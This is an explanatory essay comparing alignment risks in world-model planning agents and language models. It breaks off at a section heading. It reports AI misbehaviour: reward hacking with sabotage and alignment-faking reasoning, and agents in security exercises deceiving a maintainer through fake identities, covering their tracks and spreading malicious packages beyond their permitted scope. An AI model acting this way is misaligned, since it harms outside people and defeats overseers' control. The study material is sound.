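# Alignment risks of agents that plan with world models, compared with language models

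## How the two kinds of system choose what to do

A world-model agent is an AI system that chooses its actions by predicting their outcomes. It uses a world model, a learned predictor that takes the current state and an imagined action and gives the next state. A search procedure uses this predictor to look for actions whose predicted outcome scores well on a stated objective. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, train them further so that the text is useful.

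Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers and users intend, and it arises differently in the two designs. The builders of a world-model agent must write down its objective, and a search procedure then chooses actions to meet that objective, even if it contains mistakes. A language model has no written objective of this kind, and whatever works as its objective is spread across billions of trained numbers. The comparison has become practical because Yann LeCun, a New York University computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants world-model agents to replace language models. In *World Models* (2026), the slides for an April lecture, LeCun says that people interested in human-level AI should not work on language models at all, and he lists "controllable and safe" among the properties of the agents his company means to build.

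The term "language model" covers two kinds of system that behave differently. A next-token predictor is a language model that has had only its first training, on text. An RL-trained language model has also been trained with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The leading models of 2026 are all RL-trained.

### From predicting text to acting

Text enters a language model as tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. At every position in the training text the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss

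$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really came next and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters. If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula concerns truth or consequences. In a conversation that LeCun and Manyika (2026) published as *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun explains why the recipe suits language: the number of possible words is finite, so a network can put a probability on each, whereas nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video.

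To generate text with a language model, a program samples one token from the probabilities the model predicts, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers turn this into an agent by treating some of the text as commands, which other software runs before adding the results to the text. No step in this loop compares the outcomes that different continuations would lead to.

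Reinforcement learning changes which text a language model is likely to produce. With human feedback, the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the highly rated ones more probable. Programs and mathematical proofs often need no human rater, because a computer can run or check them. The reward is used during training, and the finished model normally answers users by sampling tokens as before, without calculating a reward.

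LeCun classes every language model agent as "action prediction", with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". This describes the plain sampling loop fairly, but it is too strong for RL-trained language models, which routinely try out and discard options in the text they produce before an answer. His own lecture opens by granting that AI writes code, passes the bar exam and wins mathematical olympiads. In the conversation with Manyika, he also concedes that some systems generate many candidate sequences and use a second network to pick the best, which he regards as a very primitive form of search. These systems usually lack a separate component that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and that a search can query thousands of times before the agent acts.

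### The parts of a world-model agent

An imaginary robot arm stands beside a kitchen table, with one camera and the instruction to clear the table. The table holds some plates, a wine glass and a mug half full of hot coffee, and a dishwasher rack is within reach. LeCun uses this chore as a test for robots. He says any ten-year-old can clear a table and fill the dishwasher without practice, and current robots come nowhere near it. But the parts of such a robot exist. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small version that controls simulated arms and blocks. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger one, V-JEPA 2-AC, which was built at Meta and moves a real arm.

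The first part is an encoder, which turns a camera frame into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises what the model has observed. LeWorldModel reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 192 numbers, while V-JEPA 2-AC uses about 360,000 per frame.

The predictor then takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. An action in V-JEPA 2-AC consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. Feeding each prediction back into the predictor with another action produces a rollout, a predicted sequence of states for a sequence of actions.

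The objective, or cost function, scores what the rollout predicts, and a lower cost is better. In both systems the user supplies a picture of the goal, and the cost is the distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of that picture. For the kitchen robot, the picture might be a photograph of an empty table.

That leaves the planner, the search procedure that looks for the cheapest actions. Its problem is

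$$(a_0^*,\dots,a_{H-1}^*) = \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{H} C_t(\hat z_t), \qquad \hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0), \quad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

Here $o_0$ is the current camera frame, $\hat z_t$ is the predicted latent state after $t$ actions, $C_t$ is the cost at that step, and $H$ is the planning horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC assign a cost only to the final state, so every term of the sum except the last is zero. LeCun's design has a task cost at the end and guardrail costs at each step on the way, which penalise unsafe states.

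A developer can give the model a different job by changing $C_t$, without retraining it. To change the behaviour of an RL-trained language model, a developer has to write a new prompt and see whether it works, or train the model again.

### What a JEPA predicts and what it omits

Both systems are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a design that LeCun proposed in 2022. A video generator has to predict the pixels of the next frame. A JEPA predicts only that frame's latent state, and training shrinks the error

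$$\lVert \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}(x), a) - \mathrm{enc}(x^+) \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is one observation, $a$ the action and $x^+$ the observation that followed. Because the encoder learns too, it can lower the error by dropping whatever the predictor cannot foresee. Assran and colleagues give the example of an object in motion, whose path the latent state should keep, against the exact position of each blade of grass in a field, which it can ignore.

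If training only minimises this error, the encoder can learn to map every picture to the same numbers, which makes prediction perfect but the encoder useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. LeWorldModel avoids it with a second training term that pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The Meta team avoided collapse differently for V-JEPA 2-AC. They first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, using a slowly updated copy of it to supply the prediction targets. They then froze the encoder and trained the action-conditioned predictor on under 62 hours of robot footage.

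The training error reflects how hard something is to predict, not whether it is safe to ignore. Maes and colleagues measured how far LeWorldModel's predictions missed when something in a simulated scene changed abruptly. The error rose sharply when an object was teleported, but changing an object's colour produced a smaller rise that was not statistically significant. They also trained small networks to read physical quantities from the latent state, and these recovered a cube's position well but its rotation badly. Rotation matters to a robot carrying a mug of coffee, and a hob that has turned red differs from a cold one mainly in colour. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 163 works, makes the general point that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe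 one.

### Searching for a plan

The planner in both systems uses the cross-entropy method, which has little in common with the cross-entropy loss of language models besides the name. The method uses only the cost of each plan it tries, not the inner workings of the world model. One round on the kitchen robot, with LeWorldModel's settings, would go like this.

1. Sample. Draw 300 candidate action sequences at random from a bell curve centred on "no movement". Most of them wave the arm about pointlessly.
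2. Rank. Run each sequence through the world model, compute the cost of the predicted outcome and keep the 30 cheapest. Perhaps these happen to bring the gripper near a plate.
3. Refit. Compute the mean and variance of those 30 and use them as the new bell curve, so that the next 300 candidates cluster around movements towards the plate.

LeWorldModel repeats this up to 30 times on its block-pushing task and 10 times elsewhere, then uses the mean of the last bell curve as its plan. With 30 rounds, it imagines 9,000 plans for each one it carries out. But if half of the kept plans pass to the left of the wine glass and half to the right, their mean runs into it. Later rounds will normally settle on one side, but only if the cost function penalizes breaking the glass. Maes and colleagues note that the method isn't guaranteed to find the best plan and gets harder to use as the number of possible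 actions grows.

Gradient planning is the main alternative. If the world model is differentiable, as neural networks generally are, calculus gives the slope of the total cost $J$ with respect to every action in the plan at once. The planner starts from some guess and repeatedly applies

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial a_t},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. LeCun traces the idea to the Kelley–Bryson gradient procedure of 1962, from the theory of optimal control. It needs far fewer trial plans than sampling does, though it can get stuck in a plan that no small change improves. Assran and colleagues leave it for future work, but they did map the cost of different movements in one reaching task and found a fairly smooth bowl, which should suit the method. The bottom of the bowl was slightly off. The true movement was 10 centimetres along one axis, and the cost reached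 its minimum at about 5: right direction, half the distance.

An error of that kind does little harm if the agent checks its position and plans again. In model-predictive control (MPC), the agent does this by executing the first part of a plan, taking a new observation and replanning from there. V-JEPA 2-AC replans after every action. LeWorldModel executes its whole plan of five steps, each a block of five simulator actions, so it cannot respond to new observations until it has taken 25 actions.

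Replanning matters more the further ahead an agent plans, since each predicted state inherits the errors of the one before. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, put a limit on the resulting loss. They define planning regret as the shortfall in the probability of reaching the goal, compared with the best possible plan, and prove that for a plan of $T$ steps

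$$\text{regret} \le 2\,T\,c\,\sqrt{R},$$

where $R$ is the model's training error for the action on which it does worst and $c$ is a constant that depends on the data. The proof assumes a world in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, and it gives a ceiling rather than a forecast. Still, the ceiling rises in proportion to the length of the plan.

### Planning in the moment, or practising beforehand

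An agent can also use a world model without searching when it chooses an action. Wang and colleagues distinguish planning with a model from learning in imagination, and this difference affects nearly every safety measure a builder might add.

V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel plan each time they choose an action. So does MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, but it searches a branching tree of possible moves instead of sampling random sequences as the cross-entropy method does. Its learned model predicts rewards, promising moves and the value of a position. It is not trained to reconstruct the board or screen, so it retains only the information about the game that helped it choose moves.

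Dreamer agents, a line begun by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn how to act before deployment. Their world model generates rollouts in latent space, and reinforcement learning on those rollouts trains a policy, a network that maps a state directly to an action. After training, the policy can run without the world model. The policy can retain false regularities from the rollouts, and there are no rollouts to inspect at run time. In one respect, a deployed Dreamer agent is therefore more like an RL-trained language model than like V-JEPA 2-AC, because a trained network outputs the next action and the objective used to train it is absent. It still counts as a world-model agent, since it learned its behaviour from a world model's predictions, but arguments that rely on an explicit objective and a visible search do not apply to it.

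### How far world-model agents have come by late 2026

Tests of V-JEPA 2-AC give a good measure of how well planning with a world model works outside games and simulations. Assran and colleagues ran it on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in its training data. In ten trials per object in each lab, it picked up a cup and placed it correctly 80% of the time, and did the same with a box 65% of the time. Octo, which learned by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials. Oddly, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in only 25% of trials when the task was just to grasp the box, so the scores probably depend a good deal on how each task is set up.

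The system needed people to supply two intermediate pictures for each pick-and-place task, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, in addition to the final goal. They also tried camera positions by hand until one worked. Each action took 16 seconds to compute, so an 18-action attempt to move one cup required nearly five minutes of planning.

LeWorldModel is much faster. It has 15 million parameters, trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours and completes a plan in under a second. However, its published tests set goals only 25 simulator steps ahead for most tasks, and the LeWorldModel paper lists short horizons as a limitation. LeCun's proposed solution is hierarchical planning, in which a coarse model plans "get to the airport" and a finer one plans how to leave the building. His slides present this largely as part of the long-term vision. *AD-E2E-JEPA*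 (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, cites early studies of hierarchical planning, as well as studies on updating the world model during planning.

The largest investment in the approach is in AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), the Paris company LeCun started after leaving Meta, where he had spent 12 years (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). It raised $1.03 billion, according to Chowdhry's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI)*. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models, described the company as being in a "research and building phase", in the words of ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

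World-model agents lag far behind language model agents in general ability. A language model takes instructions in ordinary words and can work on contracts, programs and proofs, while V-JEPA 2-AC takes pictures of the goal and moves objects on a table. A study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero released in October 2026 points the other way on one count. According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026), they report that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The study compared representations, and neither model had to act on anything. The gap in ability also skews any comparison of safety, because language models have had years of wide use in which to go wrong, while planning agents have mostly had short tasks in laboratories and simulators, where they can do little damage.

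### Five places where a planning agent can fail

When a kitchen robot smashes a glass, its world model may have predicted the breakage accurately, but its cost function gave no penalty for it. The world model is therefore often not at fault, even though it is the obvious thing to blame. Wang and colleagues recommend tracing each accident back to the first thing that went wrong, and they distinguish at least five mechanisms. Their survey is organized around a six-stage loop from data to feedback, but the five mechanisms make a better checklist for builders because each calls for a different repair.

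1. State: a jug hides the wine glass from the camera, and the latent state contains no glass.
2. Dynamics: the latent state is right, but the predictor has a tall stack of plates staying upright on a tilted gripper.
3. Objective: the photograph of an empty table matches just as well when the plates are on the floor, out of the picture.
4. Planner exploitation: among thousands of candidate plans, the search picks a strange flick of the wrist because the predictor wrongly has it landing the mug in the rack.
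5. Execution or update: the plan is sound, but the gripper closes late, or a later round of training on faulty logs makes the model worse than it was.

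## How language models go wrong, as the standard of comparison

A language model has no separate predictor or cost function, so its faults are easier to sort by training stage than by component. Some are present after pretraining on text, and reinforcement learning adds others. The faults from reinforcement learning matter more to someone choosing between designs in 2026, because the leading models are all trained with it.

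### The next-token predictor as a simulator

During training, a next-token predictor's context always comes from an existing document. Its output cannot change its later inputs, so training does not reward it for steering events towards an outcome. In this respect it is safer than a planner, which chooses actions for their effects on the world.

A language model trained only to predict text can still produce harmful text, because it learned to predict people who wrote harmful text. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a pseudonymous researcher called janus, is the best-known account of this. It compares the trained network to the laws of physics, and the characters whose words the network generates, called simulacra, to the things those laws govern. Such a network can simulate agents with any goals, as competently as its own abilities allow. If one of those characters schemes, it doesn't follow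 that the network itself is scheming, and the next prompt may produce a quite different character.

An idealised formula makes the idea more exact:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_c p(c \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $c$ runs over the kinds of author who might have written it. Suppose a prompt reads like the work of an honest financial adviser, and 1% of such texts come from swindlers. One sentence that a swindler is five times as likely to write as an honest adviser raises the probability of a swindler to about 5%, and three such sentences raise it to 56%. The model's voice can therefore change from honest to dishonest partway through a text without any change in its parameters. A developer cannot remove the swindler like a term in a cost function, because the network has to model swindlers to predict its training text well.

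### How a pure predictor could still be dangerous

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examined what could go wrong with a very capable system that only made predictions. They proposed using it by conditioning, which means describing a situation in the prompt and reading the system's prediction of what would be found there. A user might supply the title page of an excellent research paper and have the system predict the rest.

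Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that a language model will predict text as if a malign AI had written it. If the prompt asks for work beyond what any human could write, the likeliest author is a powerful AI system, and the prompt does not establish whether that system is benign. If the predicted author is malign, an accurate model would write what that AI would have written, including any trap it would have laid, and more accurate prediction makes this problem worse. They suggest conditions that make a human author more likely, such as an early date, but this helps only with work that humans could plausibly have done.

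A second danger arises when predictions affect what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, depositors may read the forecast and cause the run. Several forecasts might each come true once published, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer a harmless one.

Even so, Hubinger and colleagues considered prediction the easiest training objective they knew of to get a network to pursue, because it is so simple. They were less sure that a model still behaves as a predictor after reinforcement learning. That training might only narrow the range of characters the model plays, or it might produce something closer to an agent with its own aims.

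### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning introduces reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designers did not want. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because those tricks worked there. One trick was to end the test program early with the exit code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass.

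The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At about the same time, it also began to score worse on tests of behaviour that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about faking good behaviour in half of its responses. This spread from one narrow bad habit to many others is called emergent misalignment.

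Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts fixed the model's behaviour in chat-style tests, but misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. The team got better results by adding a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

The simulator view is a reasonable explanation. In human text, people who cheat when cheating is forbidden tend to do other bad things too, so rewarding forbidden cheating makes a bad character more probable. Rewarding permitted cheating doesn't, because breaking no rule isn't a sign of bad character. The experiment shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does, since the researchers taught the model the tricks and picked environments where they worked. Later evidence is less clear. Golechha, Black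 and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reported some emergent misalignment in a follow-up with public code. A reader of their post pointed out that the rates were low on every test but one, and that a prompt asking the model to "please hack" was associated with the highest average misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result.

For someone building a planning agent, the worrying part is how widely the error affected the language model's behavior. An error in a planner's written cost function distorts the plans it scores, and the developer can correct the function. Training a language model on a faulty reward changes the same parameters that produce the rest of its behavior. The difference is smaller for a Dreamer agent, because its policy is also trained, although that policy hasn't learned to imitate human characters as a language model has.

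### The Mythos 5 incident

The best-documented failure of a capable language model agent happened in July 2026, during capture-the-flag exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In these exercises, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

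In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

During the run, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they belonged to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. Long agent runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The AISI team returned to the point just before the malicious submission and edited that summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information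 that indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was live. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of its commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

The team also questioned the model directly from the same starting points. After about four edits, on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every sample the team observed. When they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction worked in the other 22, and operators would normally put such a limit in the prompt instead of a summary, so this last result is milder than it may sound.

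The justifications for attacking were poor. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, but a human programmer who uses such tools might have one too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and so let the model continue its task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks. They had no access to the training process, however, and describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

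Models before Mythos 5 also showed a gap between answers and actions. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from 2023 to 2025 on 328 risky situations. When asked about a risky action in the abstract, the models recognised the danger more than 98% of the time. When shown the full record of an agent taking that action, they recognised it 78% of the time on average. When they had to act in the same situation themselves, they behaved safely in at most 26% of cases. More capable models did not show a smaller gap between recognising a danger and avoiding it.

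Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model review each proposed action and send back the risky ones. Together with a step that restated each situation in general terms, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe behaviour from 18% to 80%. An agent that plans at run time has this kind of check built in, because it chooses actions using the same rule that scores their outcomes. A language model produces its verdict on an action and its choice of that action as separate texts from separate contexts, and nothing in its design forces them to agree.

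### Did the agents do what they were asked?

In an interview reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed the year's incidents on the people who built the tests. In one incident in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the sandboxes meant to contain the agents "leaky and horribly designed" and considers such incidents entirely preventable.

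Much of the record supports him. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 acted as it did to solve its assigned exercise. AISI had left internet access on and given no instruction against deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules. In September 2026 Anthropic reported four more incidents, in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during tests. In all four, the models were told there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and it found no sign that the models pursued any goal beyond the assigned task.

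However, "leaky" does not describe AISI's case well, because AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. People also mean more by alignment than doing what one was asked. AISI (2026) defines it as acting reliably as intended, which includes respecting the limits one has been given, and nobody had asked the agents for fake identities.

The four incidents in Anthropic's report also show models reacting differently to similar conditions. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it, assuming the exercise allowed this. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. In reruns, clearer signs that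 the internet was real barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though in most reruns it kept going.

A larger experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues provides the strongest evidence against a purely sandbox-based explanation. They put eight models through the same 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

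| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
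| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |

Every model faced the same exercises, so the spread from 0 to 60% must come from differences between the models. The last column shows why a low score isn't necessarily reassuring. GPT-5.5 delivered no attacks, mostly because it ran into difficulties, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might not run into them.

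The table is hard to read as a ranking of alignment for two reasons. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% may not carry over to real networks. The newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to say whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising a test.

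LeCun's explanation, given in an interview three weeks before these results came out, is useful for preventing harm, since isolation would have stopped most of it. It does much less to explain why one model attacked in 60% of exercises and another in none. It also gives builders of planning agents little reassurance. A planner with an incomplete cost function can fairly be described as an agent that does exactly what it was asked, by any means its instructions do not rule out. The instruction "Retrieve the flag", for example, includes no penalty for deceiving a maintainer. In his 2023 lecture slides, LeCun proposed solving alignment by trial and error in sandboxes, so badly built sandboxes would be a problem for his approach too.

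### Language models as robot planners

Language models already plan for robots. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 12,279 tasks, called DESPITE, to test how safely they do it. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can complete the task by leaving the knife on the table or by shutting it in a drawer, but only the drawer is safe.

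Each model received a formal description of the situation, the goal and the available actions. The description included facts such as the child's presence but did not label any action as dangerous. A program then checked each plan against danger rules hidden from the model, so the verdicts did not depend on another model. The main comparison covered 23 models on 1,044 tasks, which the team had selected because they had proved hard in other test runs.

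Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner. It failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of the tasks, but on 28.3% it produced a plan that worked and was dangerous. The study's results section lists 28.7% instead of 28.3%, which appears to include the 0.4% of invalid plans. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the safest model overall, but nearly one in five of its workable plans still triggered a danger.

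Zhang and colleagues separated two abilities. Feasibility, $F$, is the share of tasks on which the plan reaches the goal. Safety intention, $SI$, is the share on which the plan avoids danger, whether or not the robot could carry it out. Across all 23 models the share of plans that were both workable and safe came very close to the product of the two,

$$S \approx F \times SI.$$

For Gemini 3 Pro Preview this gives 0.996 × 0.716, or about 71%. Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 27 percentage points in feasibility but only 4.5 in safety intention. Larger models therefore finished more tasks safely mainly because they finished more tasks overall. Three proprietary reasoning models scored 71 to 81% on safety intention, compared with 38 to 57% for the open models. Something in their training evidently helped, but their developers have not published enough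 to show what it was.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher. The tasks also had fewer distractions than a real kitchen. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks, the share of safe, workable plans fell by 19 percentage points on average.

A search procedure would probably have done worse than the language models on the same information, so these results are not clearly a point in favour of world-model agents. In a typical task, the safe plan needs one more action than the dangerous one. A planner given only the goal and a preference for short plans would leave the knife on the table nearly every time, because its objective includes nothing about children. Often enough to matter, the language models inferred from the word "child" that the drawer was better. They had learned some of what people care about from text, though unreliably,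 whereas a planner has only what its builder puts into the objective.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun has long had a more basic objection to language models. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at MIT, supposes that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

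With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so roughly one answer in 23,000 would be right. At 100 tokens the figure is still 37%, so the probability is low because the answer is long. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. Most tokens, such as the second half of a familiar name or a closing bracket, carry almost no risk. If only one token in a hundred involves a real decision, and the model gets 1% of those wrong, a thousand-token answer contains ten decisions and comes out right 90% of the time.

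The formula also assumes that no error can be undone. Suppose instead that the model notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors. The probability becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n,$$

and with $e = 0.01$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $r = 0.99$ it is again about 90%. One could defend the original formula by pointing out that a token which leaves the set of correct answers is beyond repair by definition. But then $e$ no longer measures how often a model makes mistakes. It measures how often a model makes fatal ones, and a wrong step followed by a correction doesn't count. Nobody has reason to think that number is near 1%.

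The agent runs of 2026 show that errors do not compound in practice as LeCun described. Those in Anthropic's September report each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a run of that length produced only 100,000 tokens, $e$ would have to be below seven in a million for even odds of success. In the Mythos 5 run on PyPI, the model failed often but worked around its failures. When it could not pay for the phone number it needed to register an email address, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and opened an account. It then published three versions of its package and used credentials leaked from one of the infected machines to get into a security company's database. The purpose was bad, but an agent whose errors compounded as he described could not have come close to finishing.

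Recovery of this kind depends on feedback. An agent can see that something is wrong when a program crashes or a website rejects a registration, but it gets no error message when it is mistaken about who will be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, as the task went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. LeCun's argument fails for errors that interfere with the task, but something like it may hold for errors that only endanger other people.

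Planning agents likewise make some errors that replanning corrects and others that it does not. Replanning will correct a gripper that stops short, but if the latent state leaves out the heat of the hob, a new camera frame will not add it.

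## Writing the objective of a planning agent

A planner favours one outcome over another only if the objective gives them different scores. The builder therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a bad outcome and express it as something a computer can calculate from predicted states.

### LeCun's cost module

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper, proposed an objective with two parts:

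$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

Here $s$ is an observed or predicted state. The terms $IC_i$ make up the intrinsic cost, which the builder writes and training does not change. LeCun compares them to pain and hunger. A robot's intrinsic cost might rise with dangerous heat, excessive force on its joints or a low battery. He also suggests social terms that lower the cost when people nearby are joyful and raise it when they are in pain.

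The terms $TC_j$ make up the critic, a trained network that estimates the intrinsic cost still to come. The agent's memory stores each state together with the time and the intrinsic cost at that moment. In the simplest version, training takes an old state $s_\tau$ and shrinks the error

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2,$$

where $\delta$ is a delay. Suppose a broken glass costs the kitchen robot 5, and one in five of the glasses it remembers at the edge of a table broke soon afterwards. The estimate with the lowest squared error is the average, which is 1. The critic therefore adds about 1 to any state with a glass at the edge, and the planner has a reason to move the glass even if its horizon is too short to include the fall. If no glass has ever broken in the robot's experience, real or imagined, the critic has no grounds for charging anything.

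A third component, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the current task. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must not change, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the configurator can still change the weights of the cost's terms, and a term with a weight of zero has no effect, even if its code never changes. LeCun partly recognizes this problem, warning that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's drives, including any safety terms, hard to control. He would reserve the more flexible adjustments for the critic. A builder could go further by preventing the configurator from lowering the weights of safety terms below a set minimum.

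Human norms enter this design mostly through the critic. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the proposal, attributes changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. But a critic trained as described above only predicts intrinsic cost, so it can learn a norm only if breaking the norm tends to raise some intrinsic cost later, such as the one for people's displeasure. In another method LeCun mentions, the agent watches experts and infers the objective they seem to be pursuing.

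He prefers objectives to hand-programmed behaviour because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. This ability to adapt also allows the agent to meet the objective in ways the builder did not foresee.

### Goal pictures in place of drives

LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC have no intrinsic cost, critic or configurator. Their only objective is to reduce the distance to a goal picture, so a new task needs only a new picture. But the picture includes details that don't matter, such as the evening light and the position of the curtains, and it doesn't specify what should happen on the way to the goal.

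Distance to the goal picture can also be a poor measure of progress. In *Progress-JEPA*, Bai and Xiong (2026) used recorded demonstrations of Push-T, a simulated block-pushing task, to check whether moments further apart in time were also further apart in LeWorldModel's latent space. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. They then trained a separate cost function on the order of steps in the demonstrations, which raised the correlation to 0.95.

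Planning with the new cost raised the success rate on a simple navigation task from 97.4% to 100%. For object-handling tasks, Bai and Xiong kept the ordinary latent distance as the planning cost. The extra training had still improved the latent space, and success on a cube task rose by 14.2 percentage points.

Ordinary distance is symmetric, so the step from a whole glass to a broken one is as long as the step back, although a robot can only take the first. A learned cost that depends on direction can represent this difference. It still wouldn't protect the glass, because its training target is the number of steps between two states in a demonstration. If broken glass on the floor doesn't delay clearing the table, even a perfect measure of progress assigns no cost to it.

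### What a short cost function leaves out

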